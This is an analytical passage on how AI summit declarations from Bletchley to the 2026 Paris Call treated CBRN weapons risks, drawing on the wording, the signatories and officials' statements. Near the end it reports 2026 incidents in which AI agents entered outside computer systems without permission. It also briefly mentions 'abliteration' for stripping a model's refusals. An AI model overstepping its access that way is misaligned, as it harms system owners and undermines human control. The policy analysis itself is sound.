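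In an interview published shortly before the summit, Bouverot discussed the possibility that an AI system could escape human control, which was not on the French agenda. "There's no evidence of that risk today," she said. She recalled that the Bletchley summit took place at the height of the excitement over ChatGPT and similar tools, and added, "There was a bit of a science fiction moment." Her remarks were about loss of control and the mood of 2023, and the published interview mentions terrorists and weapons of mass destruction only in the journalist's own summary of Bletchley.

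She returned to the phrase at the opening ceremony on 10 February, saying it was time to move "from science fiction to the real world of application of AI", according to Xinhua's *AI action summit opens in Paris* (2025). RUSI reported that banners in the main hall read "AI Science, not Science Fiction". Another RUSI commentary, *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?*, describes the opening address as a dismissal of existential risk, which goes further than the sentence Xinhua quoted.

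None of these remarks concerned chemical or biological weapons. The French government had accepted the Seoul ministers' sentence about these weapons in May 2024 and had listed "malicious use" among legitimate concerns that November. Bouverot also said she wanted to work from "the level of scientific consensus". By that standard, weapons deserved a mention more than loss of control did, because the Seoul ministers had asked for more empirical data on loss of control but not on weapons.

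Her remarks therefore explain why the Paris declaration left out loss of control better than why it left out weapons. French officials may still have thought of the two as a single category, since the Seoul ministers had given both as examples of severe risk. A drafter who disliked the whole category would have left out both.

### A wider agenda

Bouverot said in the same interview, "We're broadening the conversation, compared to Bletchley Park." The News International (2025) quoted her as saying she did not want to spend the time "talking only about the risks". Her priorities included a foundation to develop public datasets and a coalition to measure and reduce AI's environmental impact. Safety came under "trust in AI", one of the summit's five themes.

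*Paris AI Action Summit Nationalism Beats Out Multilateralism* (2025), by the consultancy DGA Group, reports that panels on AI safety were dropped from the official programme and that people discussed the subject at side events instead. RUSI described hastily organised presentations about security threats, held in hotels around Paris.

Carnegie's analysis points to a possible motive. It discussed the value of resisting American and British "securitization" of AI, meaning treating AI mainly as a security problem, and warned that other countries might suspect France of protecting its own AI companies. A sentence about terrorists and weapons would fit the description of securitization well, but no French official seems to have made that connection.

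The wider agenda explains why safety got only three sentences in the final text, but it does not fully explain why weapons got none. Governments still included energy use, intellectual property and the labour market, and at Bletchley they had expressed concern about "cybersecurity and biotechnology" in only a few words. The Seoul agenda was also broader than safety, yet ministers there wrote about weapons in the same statement as innovation and inclusivity.

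### A larger group of signatories

According to CSIS, the French summit had more than 1,000 participants from over 100 countries, which made consensus much harder. A larger group usually agrees on vaguer wording, because any member can object to a specific term. The governments most likely to have objected are those that had not accepted the weapons sentence before.

The table sorts the 58 countries on the Canadian Prime Minister's published list by their position on that sentence. Some other sources give the number as 60 or 61.

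| Position on the Seoul weapons sentence | Countries that signed in Paris |
|---|---|
| Accepted it themselves (21) | Australia, Canada, Chile, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, Kenya, Mexico, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Nigeria, Rwanda, Singapore, South Korea, Spain, Switzerland, Ukraine, the United Arab Emirates |
| Covered by the EU's acceptance (22) | All the other EU member states |
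| Had not accepted it (15) | Armenia, Brazil, Cambodia, China, Djibouti, Kazakhstan, Monaco, Morocco, Norway, Senegal, Serbia, South Africa, Thailand, Uruguay, the Vatican |

About three-quarters of the signatories had already accepted the sentence, directly or through the EU. The other 15 belong to the Chemical Weapons Convention, and all except Djibouti belong to the Biological Weapons Convention. Any of them might have disliked another part of the Seoul paragraph, but they had little reason to oppose a reference to weapons they had already renounced.

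This explanation also does not easily explain why the Paris declaration left out "biotechnology". China and Brazil had both accepted that word at Bletchley. Counting EU members, 43 of the 58 Paris signatories had accepted it there, and New Zealand joined them in October 2024. The hosts could have reused this milder 2023 wording to mention the danger, but they used neither it nor the stronger wording.

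There is also no sign that China asked for weapons of mass destruction to be left out. The payments news site PYMNTS reported that Vice Premier Zhang Guoqing offered in Paris to work with other countries on AI security. The size of the group may have discouraged the hosts from trying anything specific, but France had chosen to invite so many countries, partly because the summit had a wider agenda.

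### The limit to civil uses

A reader of Digital Watch's copy of the statement might infer that the note about civil uses explains the silence on weapons, though nobody seems to have publicly offered that explanation. The note did not exclude misuse by non-state actors, which the Seoul ministers had addressed, because such misuse is not a military use.

The note may have had an indirect effect. If a government asked for the statement to cover national security, others could have replied that the subject was outside the scope of a text on civil uses. The British government wanted more on national security but has not said that it received this answer.

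### Expert reports and company commitments

Governments may also have seen no need to repeat themselves. The Australian Department of Industry wrote that the Paris statement "builds on the work of" the Bletchley and Seoul declarations, which suggests that at least one signatory considered the earlier wording still in place. Bouverot made a similar point about companies, saying that there were "already quite a lot of commitments" and that the hosts wanted to make them compatible with one another and with existing rules instead of seeking new ones.

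By February 2025 the details had moved to other documents, which were far more informative than a sentence in a declaration could be. The International AI Safety Report, published less than two weeks before the summit, has a section on biological and chemical attacks. Companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI had set their own thresholds for models that could help someone make such weapons.

The summit gave the experts and companies little prominence, which makes it less likely that the hosts meant to leave weapons of mass destruction to them. The experts' report was discussed in what RUSI called "a back room". CSIS found that many companies had kept their Seoul promise to publish safety frameworks, but that none presented its framework at the summit. Governments that relied on the earlier declarations could also have reaffirmed them in a clause.

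### Why the United Kingdom did not sign

British ministers have given much the same reasons since the day of the summit. In a written answer of 26 February 2025, reproduced by Parallel Parliament, Lord Vallance said the government "agreed with much of" the declaration but felt the text lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address "harder questions around national security and the challenge AI poses to it". Twycross (2025), another minister, repeated this almost word for word in a letter that July. Neither mentioned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons.

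Three days after the refusal, the UK government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. The press release *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* gives the development of chemical and biological weapons as its first example of the serious risks the new name was meant to reflect. Ministers may well have had such weapons in mind when they complained about national security in Paris, although the press release does not connect the new name with the refusal, and its examples also include cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse.

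It is also unclear whether Britain objected mainly to something missing from the text or to something in it. Feryal Clark, the minister responsible for AI, said in an answer of 7 March, also on Parallel Parliament, that Britain had "worked hard to agree text" that balanced opportunity with security but had not reached agreement on every part. That suggests British officials proposed wording on security and did not get what they wanted. However, *US and UK refuse to sign summit declaration on AI* quotes an unnamed person close to the government as saying the wording was "too restrictive", which sounds like a complaint about what the text contained.

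In April, Baroness Kramer asked in the House of Lords which words the government had wanted to remove. According to Parallel Parliament's *All 1 Debates between Lord Vallance of Balham and Baroness Kramer* (2025), Lord Vallance promised to write to her with "the precise details". His reply, which could show whether Britain had asked for anything on weapons, does not appear to be public.

Others doubted the official account. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute told the BBC that it was "difficult to pinpoint" what the government disagreed with, and MLex reported speculation that Britain had sided with the United States to stay on good terms. A Downing Street spokesman said "This isn't about the US", as quoted in LBC's *UK did not sign AI communique over ‘opportunity and security’ concerns*. Two commentators at RUSI read the refusal more favourably, as a possible sign that Britain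 was willing to defend the Bletchley legacy. Of these accounts, theirs comes closest to linking the refusal with lost safety wording, but it does not mention weapons.

### Why the United States did not sign

The US government gave no official explanation at the time, according to Al Jazeera's *Paris AI summit*. The nearest thing to one is Vice President Vance's speech on 11 February. In *Remarks*, Vance (2025) said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety, and warned that excessive regulation could kill a transformative industry. He added that this did not mean "all concerns about safety go out the window". He did not discuss the statement or mention chemical or biological weapons.

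A year later, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, gave a similar account of the speech. In *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit* (Kratsios, 2026), he said that Vance had wanted to refocus the conversation "from safety to opportunity". He was describing the speech, not the decision on the statement.

The reported American objections all concern language that was in the text. The Times reported in *UK and US snub France by refusing to sign AI summit declaration* that the US administration had pushed to remove references to "inclusive and sustainable" AI. An official from a signatory country blamed the refusal on the wording about multilateralism. Transformer had said the week before that American officials were unlikely to sign.

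According to RUSI, The Times reported on the first day of the summit that the United States had stipulated no reference to existential risk, environmental impacts or the United Nations. This might suggest that the United States helped to keep severe risks out of the statement, but the report fits poorly with what happened to the text. Governments kept the passages on the environment and the UN, so France evidently did not accept the full list. Existential risk was already absent from the draft of 30 January, ten days after President Trump took office, and the French plan of November had little on severe risks. Existential risk is also a much narrower category than weapons, since a chemical attack by a small group would not threaten humanity's survival.

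Four other countries that accepted both the Bletchley and Seoul texts are missing from the Paris list: Israel, the Philippines, Saudi Arabia and Türkiye. The list does not show why they are absent, and no source links any of these absences to the weapons wording.

### Was the broader text an improvement?

The organisers argued that most people would encounter AI through its effects on jobs, public services and energy use, and that a global meeting should deal with those. Some researchers had wanted this change of focus since Bletchley. Margaret Mitchell of the AI company Hugging Face thought talk of existential harm gave policymakers nothing they could act on now and had drowned out other concerns. Yoshua Bengio, who chaired the safety report and criticised governments for underestimating the risks, said he "completely" embraced the French aim of benefiting poorer countries.

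A commentary in Tech Policy Press welcomed the end of the "AI safety" label for a different reason. It argued that policymakers had used the phrase both to describe real risks to national security and cybersecurity and to placate people who feared human extinction. If so, dropping the label should have made the real risks easier to discuss plainly. The Seoul sentence on weapons described one such risk plainly, so the argument does little to justify leaving it out.

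Critics thought governments had retreated from positions they had already agreed. Max Tegmark of the Future of Life Institute said that the promising work at Bletchley had been partly undone, according to The Guardian's *‘Engine of inequality’: delegates discuss AI’s global impact at Paris summit*. According to CSIS, his institute urged countries not to sign. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called the summit a "missed opportunity". His full statement was unusual because it mentioned weapons. He wanted governments to pay more attention to security risks, such as non-state actors misusing AI for CBRN weapons.

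No government withdrew the sentence on weapons, so "abandoned" is too strong a word for it. The word is fairer for the planned proposals on thresholds, which France could have kept despite the broader agenda. RUSI's commentary criticised Paris but also warned against forcing extreme risks back into a summit with such a broad agenda. It predicted that combining them would produce only watered-down texts, and it favoured a separate process for security.

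### Which explanations have the most evidence?

The summit's wider agenda is the best-supported explanation for the silence. It appears in the French plan, Bouverot's interviews and the final text, and both defenders and critics of the summit describe it. The hosts' scepticism about catastrophic risks is the next best supported. The hosts were equally public about it, and it could explain why a drafter would not want even a clause on the subject, but Bouverot's remarks were about loss of control rather than weapons.

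These two explanations are more convincing together than separately. French officials probably wrote a new text around their own priorities and did not carry over a passage from summits whose tone they disliked, so the weapons sentence could disappear without anyone objecting to it. This does not explain why no other government got the sentence restored. Britain apparently tried to strengthen the text on security. If its proposals included weapons, somebody must have rejected them, and the omission was more deliberate than it now looks.

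The size of the group is the third-strongest explanation. It probably encouraged general language, but most signatories had already accepted the specific wording, and there is no record that the rest objected. It is less plausible that reports and company commitments had made repetition unnecessary, because the hosts gave those documents so little attention. The case for American pressure rests on a second-hand report about existential risk, and the timing makes it less likely. The limit to civil uses is the weakest explanation, since ministers at Seoul had also left military AI aside and still named chemical and biological weapons.

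## 2026: from the New Delhi summit to the Paris Call's mention of CBRN misuse

India hosted the next summit in the series in February 2026. The summit's declaration does not mention weapons or misuse, or use the words "risk" or "safety". Less than nine months later, a smaller group of governments and companies met in Paris and signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which refers to "dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains".

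### The New Delhi declaration

The AI Impact Summit in New Delhi was the fourth summit and the first in the Global South (Nolan, 2026, *India's AI Impact Summit closes with the New Delhi Declaration*). Its declaration is dated 18 and 19 February. Two days later, News On AIR's *India-AI Impact Summit concludes with adoption of New Delhi Declaration* (2026) reported 88 endorsements from countries and international organisations, while Vikaspedia's *New Delhi Declaration on AI Impact* gives 91. The list attached to the declaration's text (AI Impact Summit, 2026) has 89 endorsers: 87 countries, the EU and the International Fund for Agricultural Development, a UN agency.

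The United States, the United Kingdom and China are all on that list, the first time since Bletchley that the three have accepted the same main summit text. Russia and Iran are also on it. Of the 27 countries that had agreed to the Seoul sentence on chemical and biological weapons, all except Nigeria and Türkiye endorsed the New Delhi declaration.

The table applies the earlier word search to the New Delhi text and three later ones. The counts include words in titles, and the count for "cyber" includes longer words such as "cybersecurity".

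| Word | New Delhi, February | G7 growth statement, Evian, June | Call for Control, September | Paris Call, November |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "weapons", "chemical", "biological", "biotechnology" or "nuclear" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "CBRN" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "misuse" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "dangerous" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| "cyber" | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 |
| "frontier" | 0 | 2 | 3 | 6 |
| "threshold" | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
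| "severe" or "catastrophic" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The New Delhi governments came closest to mentioning a danger in a section headed "Secure and Trusted AI", where they noted that understanding "the potential security aspects" remained important. They did not say whose security they meant. The same sentence goes on to mention "security in AI systems", which most naturally means protecting the systems themselves from attack. In the section on science, they wanted to remove barriers to the use of AI in research but did not mention dual-use research.

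The text already had this omission before ministers arrived. The Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), a revised draft that the Council secretariat sent to national officials on 10 February, matches the final version almost word for word. An earlier draft may have covered more.

In widening the summit agenda from frontier risks to economic growth and social inclusion, India mostly continued a change that France had begun. The Week's *88 countries organisations adopt New Delhi Declaration* (2026) credited India with the change and counted the 2025 Paris summit among the earlier meetings that had stressed "frontier risks", but the Paris statement does not contain the word "frontier".

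The United States and Britain supported the New Delhi declaration after refusing to sign the Paris one a year earlier, and differences in wording may partly explain why. American officials had reportedly disliked the words "inclusive" and "sustainable" and the emphasis on multilateralism in the Paris text. None of those terms is in the New Delhi text, which promises respect for "national sovereignty" and uses the word "voluntary" ten times. These differences fit the reported objections well, but they do not prove that India chose the wording to satisfy Washington.

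Britain's position is harder to reconcile with what ministers said in 2025. They complained then that the Paris statement did not sufficiently address national security, yet they later endorsed a declaration that hardly addresses it either. Unless the government had lowered its standards in the meantime, the shortage of security language was probably not enough on its own to stop Britain from signing in Paris.

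### Evian, the Security Council and the Call for Control

The Paris Call listed five earlier efforts as groundwork for it. Two were the G7's Hiroshima process and the safety commitments that companies made in Seoul. The other three were from 2026: a G7 meeting on AI at Evian in June, the "Call for Control of Frontier AI Models" of 21 September, and a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September.

G7 leaders adopted nine statements at Evian, on subjects from cancer to drug trafficking, but none was devoted to frontier AI (Macron, 2026, *Press conference by M. Emmanuel Macron, President of the Republic*). The subject got one paragraph in the G7's *Leaders’ Statement for a More Balanced, Durable and Resilient Growth* (2026), where leaders asked finance ministers and central bankers to discuss the opportunities and risks of AI, including in the financial sector. They also asked the G7's cyber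 experts to share more information, but did not mention weapons.

The Paris signatories cited the Evian "AI meeting", presumably the working session that G7 leaders held with technology executives on the last day. According to *The Sovereignty-Cooperation Paradox Shaping the Digital Future of the G7* (Bitter, 2026), the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind attended, and the discussion covered access to frontier models, cyberterrorism and national security. Five days earlier, the US government had ordered Anthropic to suspend two of its models on national security grounds, and Anthropic had shut them down worldwide. Bitter argued that this made other G7 members more anxious about depending on American systems.

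Macron said after the session that frontier models needed better regulation to keep them away from authoritarian regimes and from people who might threaten "our cyber security or our societies". He described a planned platform on which democracies would agree common standards, and said that ministers would meet in September and that several leaders would also meet. The Paris meeting in November seems to have resulted from that plan, though it came later than he had suggested. His concern about who might obtain the models could easily extend to someone who wants to make a weapon, but the only specific danger he named was to cybersecurity.

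The signatories referred to the Security Council meeting only by its subject and date, and cited no resolution or statement. The Seoul ministers, by contrast, had cited the Council's Resolution 1540.

President Alexander Stubb of Finland and Prime Minister Jonas Gahr Støre of Norway launched the Call for Control two days before the Council met. *Presidentti Stubb ja Norjan pääministeri* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026) lists 22 leaders from 20 countries as supporters at the launch, including the president of the European Commission. *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (Stanciuc, 2026), published a day later, gives the number of countries as 21. The launch list includes Germany, Kenya, Singapore and South Africa, but not the United States, China, the United Kingdom or France. Le Monde Informatique's *Appel à renforcer le contrôle de l'IA* mentions France's absence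 in its headline.

In the one-page *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026), the leaders asked companies for mandatory testing before release and for independent evaluation, and asked governments to share reports of serious incidents. They also wanted UN members to explore an international institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". This revived the idea of thresholds, which the 2025 Paris statement had left out, and proposed a meeting of states when one is crossed, which the Seoul ministers had not specified. The leaders did not say which capabilities they meant, so the thresholds could cover help with biological weapons, hacking or escaping human control.

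The Future of Life Institute, the American campaign group that had criticised the 2025 summit, wanted a more immediate step. In *We must pressure AI companies to immediately limit the use of recursive*, Brakel (2026) responded to the leaders by demanding limits on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more capable ones. This demand also reflected a worry about control rather than weapons.

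### "Dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains"

President Macron hosted the meeting on 9 November at the Élysée Palace, on the opening day of the Paris Peace Forum. Around 50 people took part in Paris and online, according to Open Magazine's *Macron Sets Out Three AI Safety Priorities*. The French presidency published the agreed text that evening as the *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026).

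The Government of the Netherlands also provides the full text as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). CBRN appears in the first of three "strategic commitments", in which policymakers, researchers and developers promise to establish a common framework for evaluating frontier models and managing their risks. Shared standards, tools and methods "would" support the framework, with a "particular focus" on dangerous misuse, including in the cyber and CBRN domains, and on the risk from growing autonomy or "model misalignment", including loss of control.

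The signatories therefore promised to build a framework whose test methods should concentrate on CBRN misuse, among other subjects, but they did not promise to prevent that misuse. This is still more than the Seoul ministers did when they "recognized" that severe risks "could be posed". The Paris signatories used no such hedge about the danger itself and treated it as something that testers should already be working on.

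The Paris wording is closer to Bletchley's than to Seoul's. At Bletchley, governments were concerned about risks "in domains such as cybersecurity and biotechnology". The Paris signatories also wrote of "domains" and put cyber first, but replaced biotechnology with the blunter term CBRN. The Seoul ministers had left cyberattacks out of their examples of severe risk. The Paris signatories also paired misuse with loss of control, as governments had done at both earlier summits.

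The word "dangerous" also reappears in the Paris Call, where it describes misuse rather than the technology, as it had in the Bletchley draft. A government or company can therefore agree that misusing a model to make nerve gas is dangerous without conceding that the model itself is dangerous. The adjective also narrows the phrase slightly by excluding petty misuse, such as cheating in an exam.

Nobody spelled out the abbreviation, so the word search finds no "weapons", "chemical" or "nuclear" in the text. Specialists will read CBRN without difficulty.

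### What the new wording adds to Seoul and what it drops

| | Seoul ministers, May 2024 | Paris Call, November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Dangers | Chemical and biological weapons and their means of delivery | Misuse in the cyber and CBRN domains |
| Who uses the model | Non-state actors | Anyone |
| Acts | Development, production, acquisition or use | None listed |
| Minimum | Model could "meaningfully assist" | Misuse is "dangerous" |
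| Legal instruments | Resolution 1540, both weapons conventions | None |
| Next step | Proposals on thresholds before the French summit | Common evaluation framework, with no date |

The Paris wording covers more cases, including nuclear and radiological plots. It also covers a state's use of a commercial model in a secret weapons programme, if other governments would call this misuse. An accident in an automated laboratory is not misuse, but it could come under the second focus if the system had acted outside human control.

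The signatories had probably not reached a new judgement about nuclear weapons. CBRN is a set phrase that includes "nuclear" alongside "chemical", "biological" and "radiological", and the likely technical reasons for leaving nuclear weapons out at Seoul had not changed.

The Paris Call's wording is much less useful for settling disputes about test results. Under the Seoul sentence, a government could ask whether the help shown in a test was meaningful and which of the four acts it advanced. The Paris signatories left those questions to testers. Since they want common methods, they may expect technical bodies such as the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, which they mention, to supply the details. That would be a reasonable division of labour, but they set no deadline for it.

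Two other provisions are relevant to weapons but don't mention them. In one, developers acknowledged the risk of safeguards being removed, "including abliteration", a technique that strips out a model's trained tendency to refuse certain requests. Anyone can attempt this on an open-weight model, whose internal parameters the developer has published. The Seoul ministers had dealt with the same problem by judging risks "without appropriate mitigations".

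The signatories also agreed to publish the "non-sensitive" findings of their evaluations. Many findings from CBRN tests are sensitive, so the planned public repository will probably be least informative about CBRN risks.

The section on incident reports has no specific category for CBRN misuse, although the section on evaluation gives it equal rank with cyber misuse. The signatories wanted timely information about "serious cyber and AI control incidents" and "other material precursor signals of serious harm". An attempt to use a model to make a pathogen would have to fit the second, vaguer category.

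The signatories did not list any of the four summits' declarations among the efforts they credited. From Seoul they cited the companies' "Frontier Safety Commitments" rather than the ministers' statement, which contained the sentence on weapons. This was probably because companies were also signing, and the commitments were their own. Some of the governments involved had also never agreed to the ministers' statement. The abbreviation "CBRN" more probably came from the Hiroshima process, whose code of conduct already called for companies to assess chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks.

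### Who signed

The list grew within a day. On 9 November the Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) named six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations, and noted that the text remained open to new endorsements. Press reports used these totals. The latest official list found, which the Government of the Netherlands published on 10 November, has nine of each:

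- Governments: Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom
- Companies: OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI, Hugging Face, Cohere, Synthesia, Domyn and Black Forest Labs

Sakana AI, a Japanese company, is on the Canadian list but not on the Dutch one, and neither government explained the difference. The Dutch page also omits the civil society groups. The only difference in wording is that the Canadian copy omits "verification", which the Dutch and French copies include among the agreed priorities. The phrase about CBRN is the same in the Canadian and Dutch copies.

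Five of the nine governments (Canada, France, Japan, the Netherlands and the United Kingdom) had accepted the Seoul weapons sentence themselves, and the EU had accepted it for Finland. Bahrain, Norway and Sierra Leone had not been part of the Seoul agreement, so three more governments now supported a statement on the subject, whereas the 2025 statement had added none.

The United States and China did not sign the Paris Call, but *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, took part in the discussions. Google and Meta did not sign either. The signatories include two of the leading American developers, but a common framework for testing frontier models would have large gaps without Google and the Chinese laboratories.

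### The criticism that the Call lacks teeth

CeSIA, a French AI safety group, complained that the declaration had no means of enforcement, and Stanciuc noted that it set no shared risk limits. The text indeed contains no threshold, deadline or penalty. Developers promise to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and governments will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help".

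For CBRN misuse, the lack of limits matters more than the lack of penalties, which were never likely in a non-binding instrument. Without limits, two companies could get the same result from the same test, reach opposite conclusions about whether to release a model, and both keep their commitments. Governments had identified this problem in Seoul and planned proposals to address it.

Some passages are firmer than the criticism suggests. Developers committed to mechanisms that can shut a model down, even during training and internal use, whereas the Seoul ministers had limited their own role to commercially or publicly available models. All the signatories promised "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. How much this achieves depends on those authorities, and the promise adds nothing in a country that has no such standards.

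None of the signatories appears to have replied to CeSIA. Macron said on the day of the meeting that everyone had made commitments on evaluation, alerts and the responsibility of developers. The British government apparently sees the Call as a step towards something wider, since Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reported that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 in 2027.

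### What changed between the two Paris texts?

France hosted both meetings, 21 months apart. At the first, 58 countries signed a statement that didn't mention weapons or misuse. The clearest documented difference between the meetings is their purpose, since the 2025 summit covered work, culture, energy and many other topics, while the 2026 meeting was about the safety and security of frontier models. After the first summit, commentators at RUSI recommended a separate process for security, and the second meeting was close to that. The New Delhi summit supports purpose as the explanation, because it also had a broad development agenda and no mention of weapons.

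The incidents of summer 2026 are also a documented cause of the renewed attention to safety. OpenAI and Anthropic had reported that their AI agents entered outside computer systems without permission. Helsinki Times' *OpenAI and Anthropic incidents fuel pressure for AI regulation* (2026) described growing pressure for rules in the United States, the EU and the UN as a result. The leaders behind the Call for Control referred to such incidents directly, and the Paris signatories cited that call. Macron, whose envoy had spoken in 2025 of moving on from science fiction, wrote on 9 November that AI's rapid progress brought "real risks to our collective security" and that people had already seen this.

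However, the incidents involved hacking and loss of control, so they explain the shutdown mechanisms, the alerts and the word "cyber" much better than they explain "CBRN". The Call for Control, which came out of the same events, does not mention weapons.

The size of the group is not a strong explanation either. Although nine governments can agree on blunt words more easily than 58 can, the ten governments in the leaders' session at Seoul did not mention weapons, and neither did the 20 countries behind the Call for Control. Of the six governments that first signed in Paris, all except France had been among those 20, so those five left weapons out in September and accepted "CBRN" in November.

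The main changes in those seven weeks were that France was the host and that companies were signing. Large developers already tested their models for CBRN risks and had their own risk thresholds, and the abbreviation appears in the Paris Call where the signatories describe evaluation. In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had proposed independent evaluators inside AI companies, shared safety standards and international cooperation, according to Helsinki Times' *AI leaders call for slower development as OpenAI rules out 2026 IPO* (2026). After the 2025 summit, he had asked governments to pay more attention to the misuse of AI for CBRN weapons. The term could plausibly have come from the companies, but this is an inference from timing and vocabulary. Japan and the United Kingdom joined too late to have introduced it, unless they helped draft the text before signing.

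Newer findings about what models can do may also have mattered. The Frontier Model Forum, to which several signatories belong, published its firmer assessment of biological risks in 2026. Officials who had read such assessments had better grounds for naming the danger than their predecessors at Bletchley. But the Paris signatories cited no study of chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks, and Macron did not mention one in his published reasons. No draft of the Call appears to be public, so it is unclear when the phrase entered the text or who proposed it.
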